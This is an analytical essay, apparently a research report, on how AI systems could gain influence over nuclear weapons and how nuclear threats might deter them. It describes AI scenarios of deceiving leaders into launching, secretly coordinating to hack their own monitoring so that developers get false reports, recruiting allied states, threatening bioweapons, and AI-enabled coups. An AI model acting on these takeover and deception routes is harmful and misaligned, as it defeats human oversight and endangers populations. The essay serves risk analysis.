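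Even a very good search might not be enough. Suppose an AI system has to destroy 300 launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of success with each. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and on average three will survive. One of the three could be a submarine with dozens of warheads. The system would need a success rate of almost 99.8 per cent per launcher to have an even chance of destroying them all. The outcomes would not be independent if a single fault could disable every weapon at once, so a flaw in shared communications could be more dangerous than a very good way of finding submarines.

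Goldstein and Salib think a state that feared for its arsenal might respond by giving more people launch authority or building a dead hand, perhaps one that fires unless somebody keeps cancelling the launch. A weak state might hide a stockpile of warheads and threaten to detonate it where it was stored, which no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib suggest this could cause a nuclear winter, a severe cooling of the climate. That is doubtful if the site is remote, because most models of nuclear winter depend on smoke from burning cities.

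These precautions would make a state harder to disarm, but would also make accidental or unauthorised launches more likely. An AI system that tried to block launches could provoke one. A government whose satellites and communications began to fail during a crisis might conclude that an enemy was about to kill its leaders, and fire while it still could.

### Causing a government to fire

An AI system could also cause a nuclear strike while people still held all the launch codes and keys. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without directly controlling the weapons.

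A later RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, distinguishes two kinds of deception. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, "soft" disinformation means messages about an adversary or a political system that lead decision-makers to think a strike is necessary, while "hard" disinformation means manipulated technical data or signals.

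To succeed with either, an AI system would need access to sources that leaders trust, and its story would have to be consistent with everything else they could check. Leaders might be able to consult allied intelligence and call the other side on a hotline, and a secure second-strike capability would give them time to do so. The deception would be easier if, as Shanahan fears, AI had already given leaders false confidence in their information.

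Deceiving a government into a launch is probably the most plausible of the four routes in the near future, because it requires no access to the weapons. But the AI system could not reliably choose the targets or stop the war once missiles were in the air, and it could not use the weapons to bargain. This route would therefore suit a system, or a human saboteur, that wanted destruction, but would be much less useful to a system that wanted power.

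### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied whether an AI system could kill every human being. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. In each case, they asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

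They considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately put AI into the decision chain, AI could deceive the people in that chain, or AI could take unauthorised control through computer networks in a future when safeguards were weak. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by any of these routes.

Even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer argues, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population, mainly because people are too numerous and too widely dispersed. Fires in the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. The team could not rule out extinction from engineered pathogens, and found that mass production of extremely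 potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. It also noted that nuclear strikes on surviving population centres could make a pandemic more dangerous.

The team identified four things that an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
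- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

They concluded that an AI system would need all four to succeed. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

The nuclear finding is reassuring about extinction, but it is little evidence of whether an AI system could seize the weapons. It depends mostly on the size of the arsenals and how widely people are spread out, so it would hold even if an AI system controlled every warhead. A few hundred warheads could still kill tens of millions of people, and whoever controlled them would have enormous influence over governments.

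The Existential Risk Observatory makes a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that the decisive event is the loss of control, after which an AI system could kill people by simple means and take as long as it liked. That argument is reasonable if people have lost control permanently, but the Observatory doesn't explain how an AI system would take control from nuclear-armed states, which could use their weapons against its data centres.

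### Working through allies

To explain how that might happen, Shulman assumes that many AI systems all want to take over, can coordinate, and have already hacked the computers people use to train and monitor them. In this scenario, their developers keep getting good reports and believe that everything is under control.

If these systems could wait, they might never need to threaten anyone. Countries that distrusted each other would build automated industries and armies with AI's help, and eventually the armies would stop obeying orders. But some systems might act sooner to avoid being discovered or replaced by newer models. People could still destroy the data centres at that stage, so Shulman thinks the systems might develop a biological weapon capable of killing most of humanity and threaten to release it if attacked, much as the superpowers use their nuclear arsenals as a deterrent.

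AI systems could also offer rewards. Shulman imagines them approaching a country that lagged behind in AI, and mentions North Korea, China and Russia. The country would provide workers, server farms and sites for building robots, and receive advanced technology in return. AI could help its forces find enemy submarines and mobile missiles and disable enemy computers, until the country was too dangerous to attack. If the country already had nuclear weapons, those weapons might protect the AI systems' servers even while people controlled every launch.

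Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. A small Spanish force with better weapons became the centre of a coalition that overthrew the Aztec empire. Most of the coalition's soldiers were local people, whom the Spanish later subjugated. The case shows that a weak newcomer can win by exploiting other people's rivalries. But smallpox also did much of the damage, and the Aztecs' enemies had no earlier example to learn from about how such an alliance might end, whereas modern governments have several.

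Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept such an offer. Shulman replied that each government might fear another would accept first, and that the AI systems would negotiate better than any human politician. He added that the AI systems might also threaten to kill individual leaders who refused. He accepted that trust would be a problem, but thought the AI systems could begin with benefits the ally could verify immediately.

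Goldstein's paper gives reasons to think the trust problem would be severe. He uses a standard model in which both sides usually do better by making a deal than by fighting, because war destroys some of what they are fighting for. Deals fail when the two sides disagree about who would win, or when one cannot trust the other to keep its word. Both problems are likely with AI systems, whose abilities are hard to measure and may grow quickly. A government that made the deal Shulman describes would strengthen a partner that might not need that government a year later. A desperate government might still accept, but a cautious one could refuse and warn everyone else, so each offer would put the whole plan at risk.

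Shulman shows that an AI system could have great influence over nuclear-armed states without holding any warheads. But his argument depends heavily on assuming that nearly all advanced AI systems are secretly on the same side. If some remained loyal to people, they could expose the others or help governments defend themselves.

### A coup with loyal AI

The human allies could also be inside the government that already has the weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a head of state, a military officer or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed people to carry them out, though sometimes very few. The paper cites Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out a coup in 1981. With AI-controlled drones and robots, one person might be able to carry out a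 coup alone.

Military AI systems might be openly loyal to a leader, for example because a president insisted that they obey the commander-in-chief, or secretly loyal to someone else. The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later generations, including systems that armed forces eventually bought. A small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else might also take over military systems built by others. Most of these routes require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and armed forces that have deployed it widely.

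Davidson and colleagues' argument implies that the codes and locks on nuclear weapons may not stop someone who takes over a state. They keep out people who have no authority to launch, but someone who takes over a state may also take over that authority. The remaining safeguard is that officers might refuse to obey. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders, probably preventing a greater catastrophe.

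A similar refusal may have mattered in the Soviet Union in August 1991, when plotters isolated President Gorbachev and cut him off from his nuclear briefcase. The plotters included the defence minister, who had his own briefcase. By some accounts, the commanders of the nuclear forces agreed among themselves to ignore any launch order from the plotters. If AI systems loyal to the plotters had replaced those commanders, no one would have been in a position to make that agreement.

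Armed forces would probably automate nuclear crews later than most other units. But people plotting a coup might need loyal machines only in the capital. Crews elsewhere could then receive a properly authenticated order without knowing that a coup had happened. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and make it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support.

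A successful coup would at first leave a person in charge of the weapons. But Davidson and colleagues point out that the AI systems might only pretend to share the new ruler's aims and later seize power themselves. By then the ruler would have replaced the people who could have resisted the AI systems.

### Could an AI system survive the war?

However an AI system gained control of nuclear weapons, it would have a strong reason to avoid using them on a large scale. It would depend on electricity, chips and cooling equipment, and on the people who maintain them. A nuclear war would destroy many power stations and factories and kill many of those people. For this reason, the RAND team included the ability to operate without human maintainers in its list. In its pandemic scenario, the team expected the infrastructure AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died.

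Shulman thinks this restraint could eventually disappear. Training constantly creates and deletes copies of AI systems, so a system might not care whether any particular copy survived. If it had a remote, automated facility that could gradually rebuild an industrial economy, it could accept the loss of everything else and might even start a nuclear war to get rid of its human opponents.

He concedes that building such a facility would be extremely demanding technologically. Chip factories alone depend on huge supply chains, so with current technology the facility would have to be very large. A smaller one would need machines that nobody has invented yet. Without such a facility, an AI system would have much more to lose than to gain from a large nuclear war. A small strike on a country with few data centres or chip factories would harm the AI system far less, provided nobody retaliated.

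## What could a nuclear strike do to an AI system?

A threat works only if it endangers something its target cares about. Nuclear threats can work on governments because leaders don't want to die or lose their cities. An AI system has no city of its own, and it might not mind if one of its copies stopped running. But computers and electricity make almost any goal easier to reach, so a system that planned ahead would have reason to protect both. It might also want to protect people, because it served them or because it needed their work.

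No threat could influence a machine that only follows fixed rules, like the doomsday machine Herman Kahn imagined. Anyone who wanted to deter its use would have to threaten the government that switches it on. But an AI system that weighs consequences might change its plans if it would lose enough in a strike.

### Data centres as targets

The most advanced AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a large city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts available for its computers. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its data centre figures on satellite images,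 permits and company statements, and expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The five biggest sites planned for 2027 and 2028, all in the United States, would have about 9,100 megawatts between them. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are less than 10 kilometres apart. A typical strategic warhead can wreck ordinary buildings about five kilometres away, so one or two per site would be enough to wreck most of them.

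But most AI chips are outside the largest data centers. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that its list covered only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. An attacker who destroyed every site on it would have left about three quarters of that capacity intact. The attack would also disrupt training more than use, because companies build giant sites largely to train new models, whereas a finished model can run on far fewer chips. It could therefore delay the next generation of AI for years while existing models kept running elsewhere.

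An attacker doesn't need nuclear weapons to hit a data centre. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails, but the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruption.

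The rest of Amazon's 39 regions kept working. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as local and limited, and notes that guards and fences protect such sites from intruders, not missiles. Repairs have been slow. The damaged sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

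If a few drones can close a data centre for six months, a nuclear threat against the same building adds fairly little. It would add more if the site were deep underground or had good air defences, or if the attacker wanted to destroy a whole region's power stations and data centres at once. Location also limits who could make such a threat. Most of the large sites Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, so threatening to bomb them would mean threatening Americans if the threat came from an American president, or a nuclear-armed state if it came from a foreign leader.

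### Copies, chips and power

A trained model is a file of numbers. With a trillion numbers at two bytes each, the file is two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. An AI system that had spread copies of itself around the world would be very hard to wipe out. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 copies would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all, and the same arithmetic applies to hidden missile launchers.

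Copies help an AI system survive a nuclear strike only if they are stored far enough apart. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf permanently lost data in the Iranian strikes. AI companies guard their most valuable models against theft, which gives them a reason to keep few copies. A model that had never escaped its developer's control might therefore exist in only a handful of places.

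A copy on a drive also can't do anything until a person or machine loads it onto suitable chips and supplies power. Copies that seem independent may all rely on the same few suppliers. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. If a war destroyed its factories, existing chips would keep running, but they would fail over the following years and there would be few replacements. Electricity is a more immediate weakness, since backup generators need fuel deliveries and a damaged grid needs people to repair it.

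An AI system may care more about the people it serves than about any of this equipment. If a government gave a system some control over its forces, and the system really did protect the country's interests, an enemy could deter it in the usual way, by threatening the population. Having many copies of itself would not change this. A misaligned system might care about people only for their labour, in which case threatening a city would deter it only if it needed workers there, such as engineers.

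### What an electromagnetic pulse would do

Since destroying copies of an AI system one by one seems hopeless, some people have suggested attacking electronics over a wide area. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere sends out gamma rays, which knock electrons off air molecules below. The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, which produces a burst of radio energy called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Its fastest part, E1, can damage small electronics. A slower part, E3, drives currents through long power lines.

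The United States saw the effect in July 1962, when it exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse (EMP) set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, some 1,450 kilometres away, and put out 36 strings of streetlights, according to Power Magazine. Each string had about ten lights, so the pulse put out a few per cent of the streetlights on the island of Oahu. A study from Sandia National Laboratories, *Did high-altitude EMP cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident?*, found that the pulse was strong enough to blow the fuses, and that the angle of each circuit affected which ones failed. The bomb also damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the American Physical Society.

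Starfish Prime is a poor guide to what would happen today. Electronics in 1962 were sturdier and much rarer, and the bomb exploded too high to produce the strongest pulse on the ground. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* says that E1 peaks when the explosion is about 75 kilometres up and is much weaker above 100, although higher explosions affect a wider area. It also says the damage would probably be patchy. A pulse might destroy one device and spare an identical one a few metres away because the two face different directions.

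Experts also disagree about the power grid. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, studied the question for three years, using scenarios from Los Alamos and laboratory tests. EPRI (2019) concluded that a pulse could cause regional blackouts but would do little damage to large transformers, and it found no support for predictions of a nationwide blackout lasting months. A military task force, EDTF (2019), replied that the institute had assumed an explosion at 200 kilometres instead of 75, which cut the peak strength of E1 by about 65 per cent. The physics that CSIS describes supports this criticism of the peak, though a lower explosion would also affect a smaller area.

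### Vermeer's study of last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) asks whether such pulses could stop an AI system that had escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity. Vermeer, who also led the RAND study of extinction, considers only actions with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

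Vermeer starts from a standard estimate that E1 can reach 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a one-centimetre wire would pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth, leaving about 50 volts in the same wire. Large data centres may well have such shielding, and many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. He concludes that nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

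The pulse would also be strong over only a small part of the area it reached. One explosion at an altitude below 100 kilometres could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would get more than three quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that level would take 50 to 100 explosions. At 100,000 square kilometres per explosion, covering a tenth of the Earth's land (15 million square kilometres) would take 150 explosions, and covering all of it would take about 1,500. The United States has more warheads than that, but it would also need suitable missiles, and it would have to pause between explosions while the atmosphere recovered. Nobody knows how long the pauses would have to be, and the AI system could use them to prepare.

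The explosions would kill hardly anyone directly, but people would die later as power cuts disrupted hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries. CSIS quotes a congressional commission's 2008 warning that many people might eventually die for lack of basic necessities. People would also lose computers and communications they needed to fight the AI system. Vermeer thinks the attack could leave humanity worse off if the system had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups.

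Other nuclear states might also mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. The United States could try to warn them, but Russia and China would have to trust the warning while American missiles were on their way to cripple their power grids. Vermeer therefore doubts that pulses are a viable option. They might work against a short list of known data centres, but authorities could simply cut off the electricity to those.

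His other two options have similar problems. One is to shut down the internet, for example by taking over the 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States, that run the main directory of internet addresses. A capable AI system could keep its own list of addresses, and a shutdown would at best contain it. The other is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the escaped system or use up its computing power. Vermeer thinks these are more promising but highly speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

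He deliberately leaves out attempts to deter or persuade an AI system. His findings still matter for deterrence, because a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would badly hurt the side that made it and might not hurt the target.

### Who gets the blame?

To deter an attacker, a state must also be able to tell who attacked. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which 50 participants across four sessions faced this problem while playing senior American officials advising the president. Seventeen of the participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were policy analysts.

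In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The organisers didn't tell the participants who was responsible, and in every session they tried to work it out, because the best response to one culprit could rule out the best response to another. If China was behind the attack, the participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped control, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

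In the second half, a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer networks worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were. Participants in every session wanted to strike back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also asked for a better understanding of the AI system's motives, which they would have needed to threaten anything it valued.

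The exercise suggests how much damage blaming the wrong culprit could do. Some participants who suspected China were considering steps towards a war with a nuclear power over something China hadn't done. The exercise doesn't measure how hard it would be to identify a real culprit, since the organisers withheld the answer at first and then supplied it. A hostile AI system could exploit mistaken blame by leaving evidence that pointed to a rival state, and threats of retaliation would do little to restrain it if it expected somebody else to be punished.

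Even if a government correctly identified its attacker, it might have nowhere to aim. AI agents running on hijacked servers in dozens of countries have no territory of their own, and a nuclear strike on those servers would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the attack.

### Which AI systems could be deterred?

The damage a nuclear strike could do to an AI system, and so the system's reason to give in to a threat, depends heavily on where it keeps its computers. Suppose a system could increase its computing power by 20 per cent if it ignored a threat and no strike followed. If the strike came, it would gain nothing and lose whatever the strike destroyed. A system in three known data centres might lose 90 per cent of its computing power, so it would do better to give way if it thought the chance of a strike was above 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 per cent. A widely copied system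 might lose only 5 per cent, so it would give way only if it thought the chance was above 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the value the system places on computing power is proportional to the amount it has.

Nuclear threats are most likely to work against a system that depends on a few sites an enemy can find, or that cares about the people of a particular country. They would probably fail against a system that had spread secretly or one that wanted destruction for its own sake. They might also fail against a system that expected its developers to delete it soon, because, like a dictator about to lose a war, it would have little left to protect.

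For now, even a widely copied AI system would have a lot to lose from a large nuclear war, because it would still need human industry. It would depend on that industry more than humanity would. The survivors expected in RAND's study could farm with simple tools, but they couldn't make advanced chips, and the system would stop running when its last working chips failed or lost power.

That would change if AI systems could maintain and expand their own industry. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient" AI as a population of AI systems with the mines, factories, chip plants, power stations and robots to keep growing without human labour, even if a plague killed everyone. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk, thinks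 it could take 50 years or longer, and points to the slow progress of robots and self-driving cars. His examples are relevant because self-sufficiency depends on physical work as well as intelligence, including machines repairing one another.

A self-sufficient AI system might have less reason to avoid nuclear war than people do. Much of the suffering after a nuclear war would come from hunger, disease and radiation sickness. Machines don't eat or catch diseases, and most can withstand far more radiation than people. The system could switch off some of its copies for years while robots rebuilt the power supply, and it would not need a working society afterwards. Shulman suggested that such a system might even start a nuclear war.

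The industry would still be vulnerable, since blast and fire destroy factories whoever runs them. Cotra's definition doesn't require the industry to be spread out. A population of AI systems could manage entirely without people and still get all its chips from one plant. A single warhead would then be a serious threat to it until it had built another plant elsewhere.

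## Why would AI systems threaten one another?

If one warhead could destroy an AI system's only chip plant, the system would have a strong reason to care who controlled that warhead. Turchin and Denkenberger expect such risks to lead even a well-meaning system to arm itself, and two armed systems might then threaten each other. Nobody can observe such systems yet, so the evidence is mostly theory and comparison with states, along with some experiments on language models.

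### The case for arming

Turchin and Denkenberger use "militarisation" to mean acquiring anything that lets a system kill an opponent or change its will without negotiating, so hacking tools can count as well as missiles. They expect an ambitious system to treat its owners, nuclear-armed states, research teams that might build competitors, and developers who might start a second copy of it with different goals as possible threats. If another advanced system already existed, it might be the hardest opponent.

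The more closely AI systems followed one another, the less time each would have to deal with its rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that each succeed at a random moment within the same year. The first two successes would be about eight hours apart. They concede that most real teams work on narrower kinds of AI, and with ten teams the average gap would be about a month. But close races do happen, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed rival patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

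A system in a race like this would have to act before it was superintelligent. Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to prefer simple, brutal plans because they take less computation to work out. It might provoke a nuclear war, release a fairly basic biological weapon or spread a virus that disabled the world's robots. A more advanced system could probably win without killing anyone. They add that causing a catastrophe would help only a system with its own energy supply and a safe location, not one that still depends on human industry. A dependent system could still threaten a catastrophe, though, and they think even a benevolent system might do so to get its way.

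Suppose that two systems appear at once and both want to benefit humanity. If they could confirm that their goals were the same, one could switch itself off, or they could merge. But each might suspect the other of lying. They could show each other their source code, as some researchers have suggested, but Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a system could fake it. Without proof, both would prepare for war, and weapons would also strengthen each side's position in negotiations. Their concern for human lives could even make the threats worse, because each could threaten to hurt people unless the other shut down.

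The Polish writer Stanisław Lem described a similar race in his 1959 novel *The Investigation*. One of its characters reasons that once the superpowers had built all the bombs they could use, they could improve only their commanders' brains, so both would build strategic computers. A machine that could see ten moves ahead would always beat one that saw eight or nine, so each machine would first demand more capacity, and would also need more data about society and more control over it. A parliament that stopped to debate the machine's budget would let the enemy pull ahead, so parliaments would lose their say. The Earth would become a chessboard for two mechanical players, and the character concludes that their game would be worse than nuclear war.

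Lem was right about the pressure to compete, but he expected governments to feel it most. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that private companies have so far driven the AI race more than governments have, and that no state has ever used AI to run a planned economy.

### Goals, rivals and referees

The argument for arming doesn't apply to a system built for a limited task, which may have no enemies. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that such a system would either lose to more ambitious ones or temporarily adopt military goals, as civilians become soldiers in wartime. They assume a fight for survival has already started. If an AI system that schedules trains came under attack, its owners and their government would have good reason to defend it, and it wouldn't need an army of its own.

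The rivals also have to be strong enough to hurt each other. If one system were far ahead, it could disarm the rest without bargaining. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft philosophy paper, examines whether the future would have one dominant superintelligence or several. Turchin and Denkenberger report that Nick Bostrom expects the leader's advantage to grow because further improvements would become easier, while Roman Yampolskiy argues that progress may slow, letting followers catch up. Nuclear weapons would make a large lead less decisive, as they do between states.

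Finally, the argument assumes that nobody could enforce a deal between the systems. Two companies in dispute usually go to court, and AI systems running on their servers are subject to the same courts, at least through their owners. The assumption is more plausible for systems that control states, have escaped human control or are stronger than any government. Turchin and Denkenberger list, as one peaceful alternative, an internationally controlled "AI nanny" that would prevent dangerous systems from appearing. But a system strong enough to police superintelligent systems would be very dangerous if it had the wrong goals.

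### Why rational parties fight

States have no authority above them either, yet they settle most of their disputes without war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states sometimes fight when a deal would spare both sides the losses of war. Goldstein uses Fearon's model to judge deals between people and AI systems.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute 100 units of computing power. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner would take all 100 units, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. War is then worth an average of 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40, units to each. Both would do better than this with any split that gives A between 40 and 60 units. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would lose A and B the equivalent of shares *a* and *b* of the prize, both would prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between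 *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

This assumes that the rivals can divide the prize and don't enjoy gambling. Fearon doubts that many prizes are indivisible, because rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

The range of acceptable deals can disappear if both sides are too optimistic. If A and B each expect to win 80 per cent of the time, each values war at 70, and no split of 100 can give them both 70. They could compare their evidence, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, and proving that strength might reveal how it planned to win. Fearon sees this problem in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence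 on Russian forces and a good plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have weakened it.

War can also break out when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose A is improving quickly and will soon win 90 per cent of the time. War will then be worth 80 to A, so B can expect at most 20 from a later settlement. B therefore prefers to fight now, when war is worth 40 to it. A would promise B a permanent 45 to avoid this war, but nothing would make A keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an attack.

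A could try to prevent the war by giving B much more for now, or by limiting its own growth in a way that B could check. Goldstein thinks both would be difficult with AI. New abilities may appear suddenly, leaving little time to adjust a deal gradually. The two sides might also be bargaining over whether an AI system may improve itself, and any agreement on that would change the odds of winning a later war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states and finds a significant risk that some would attack first during a race to build advanced AI.

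A large advantage in striking first causes a similar problem. If whichever side attacked first would win 70 per cent of the time, a surprise attack would be worth 60 to each, and no split could give both sides that much. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. He thinks this problem rarely causes a war by itself, though it reduces the number of deals that can last.

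Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive. If each side would lose 60 by fighting, war is worth −10 to each, and neither will start one. Even if A were about to become much stronger, B would do better to give up the whole prize than to fight. But since both sides now prefer any split to war, including 100–0, the losses from fighting no longer do much to limit which splits they might agree on. A side can then gain by convincing the other that it will fight unless it gets what it wants. Human leaders have hoped to do this with automatic missiles.

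If A has irrevocably committed to fight unless it gets at least 80, B must choose between 20 and −10, and will take the 20. But if both have made this commitment, they can't both get 80, so war follows, even though both would have preferred any peaceful split.

### What might be different about AI systems

One AI system might be able to read another's code, whereas governments can't observe each other's intentions directly. Some game theorists study programs that inspect each other before acting. Such a program might cooperate only if it finds that the other is bound by the same rule. If A and B could inspect each other reliably, neither could bluff about its intentions, and A could prove that it would keep its promise to leave B with 45.

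Even if B had a complete and genuine copy of A, it might still not know how A would behave in a nuclear crisis. Goldstein points out that the developers of a modern AI system themselves have little insight into its plans. Like a government with automated missiles, A would also have to prove that the code really controlled its weapons, without helping B to disable them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests a more modest approach in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. An AI system could hand a decision to a subagent, a separate program bound by instructions that others can audit. A short program that controls a few missiles would be much easier to check than an entire AI system, but somebody would still have to confirm that nobody could bypass it.

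AI systems might also commit themselves more firmly than people can. A leader who has promised to retaliate can change his mind at the last moment, but an AI system could rewrite itself so that it was unable to back down, or appoint a successor that was unable to. This would make promises more reliable and prevent some wars, but it would also make threats more credible.

Copying complicates such commitments. A could bind the copy that negotiates with B and secretly keep another that was unbound. But A could also lend B a copy to run through thousands of simulated crises, so that B could see how often it backed down. A would have to keep the copy from realising that it was in a test. Copies of the same system might also have little to fight about if they shared a goal in the outside world. If each cared mainly about its own survival, they would be rivals like any others, and Turchin and Denkenberger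 include such "brothers" among a system's possible opponents.

The most complete solution would be for A and B to merge their goals. They could build a successor that spent half of the 100 units on A's aims and half on B's, then shut themselves down. It would no longer matter that A had been about to become stronger, because A would no longer exist. But both would have to trust the successor and give up their weapons at about the same time, and a side that had hidden an armed copy of itself could take everything.

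In some respects, two AI systems might avoid war more easily than an AI system and humanity would. Goldstein worries that people and AI would analyse the same evidence differently and would lack shared conventions for limiting a war, such as sparing cities. Two systems with similar training might agree more readily about who would win and which targets to leave alone.

### Racing to commit

The table shows what A and B would receive, with A's result first, if war did damage worth 60 to each of them. It assumes that two flexible systems would split the prize equally.

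| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to demand 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A binds itself to demand 80** | 80, 20 | −10, −10 |

If A cannot see what B has done, it should bind itself whenever it thinks there is less than an even chance that B has already done so. At even chances, binding gives A an average of (80 − 10) / 2 = 35, and staying flexible gives it (50 + 20) / 2 = 35. So when each system binds itself half the time, neither can gain by changing its choice. They then go to war one time in four and average 35 each, although both would get 50 if they both stayed flexible.

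If one AI system can see what another has committed to, the other gains by committing first. Each system therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand. Researchers call this a commitment race. It can end badly even if neither system is greedy. For example, two systems might each commit only to punishing bullies, and discover after committing that they disagree about which demands count as bullying.

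The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how two AI systems might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Both would then be committed to incompatible demands. They could avoid this by each promising to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But a rival that knew about such a promise could exploit it by demanding a lot, so each might decide not to make it.

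A well-designed system might refuse to reward this tactic. Suppose B considers 50 fair and A demands 80. B could give in at random two thirds of the time. A would then expect 2/3 × 80 − 1/3 × 10, or 50, the same as from a fair demand. If B gave in slightly less often, A would expect less than 50 from demanding 80. This policy deters A only if A understands it before binding itself and the two have similar ideas of fairness. If A is already committed, the policy leads to war about a third of the time.

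People who have studied the problem disagree about how hard it is. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that a system could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025, the author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post now claims only that its solution could keep a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster. Another proposal is a waiting period, during which each side could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But each might wait for the other to withdraw first, and a waiting period can't undo a binding commitment that one side has already made in secret.

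AI systems that threatened each other with doomsday devices would risk ending the world, not just losing a war. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that catastrophe would be inevitable if several AI systems built such devices with conditions that could not all be met. For example, one device might explode if a disputed chip factory kept running, and another if it closed. Herman Kahn similarly expected each superpower to use its doomsday machine to forbid the other's.

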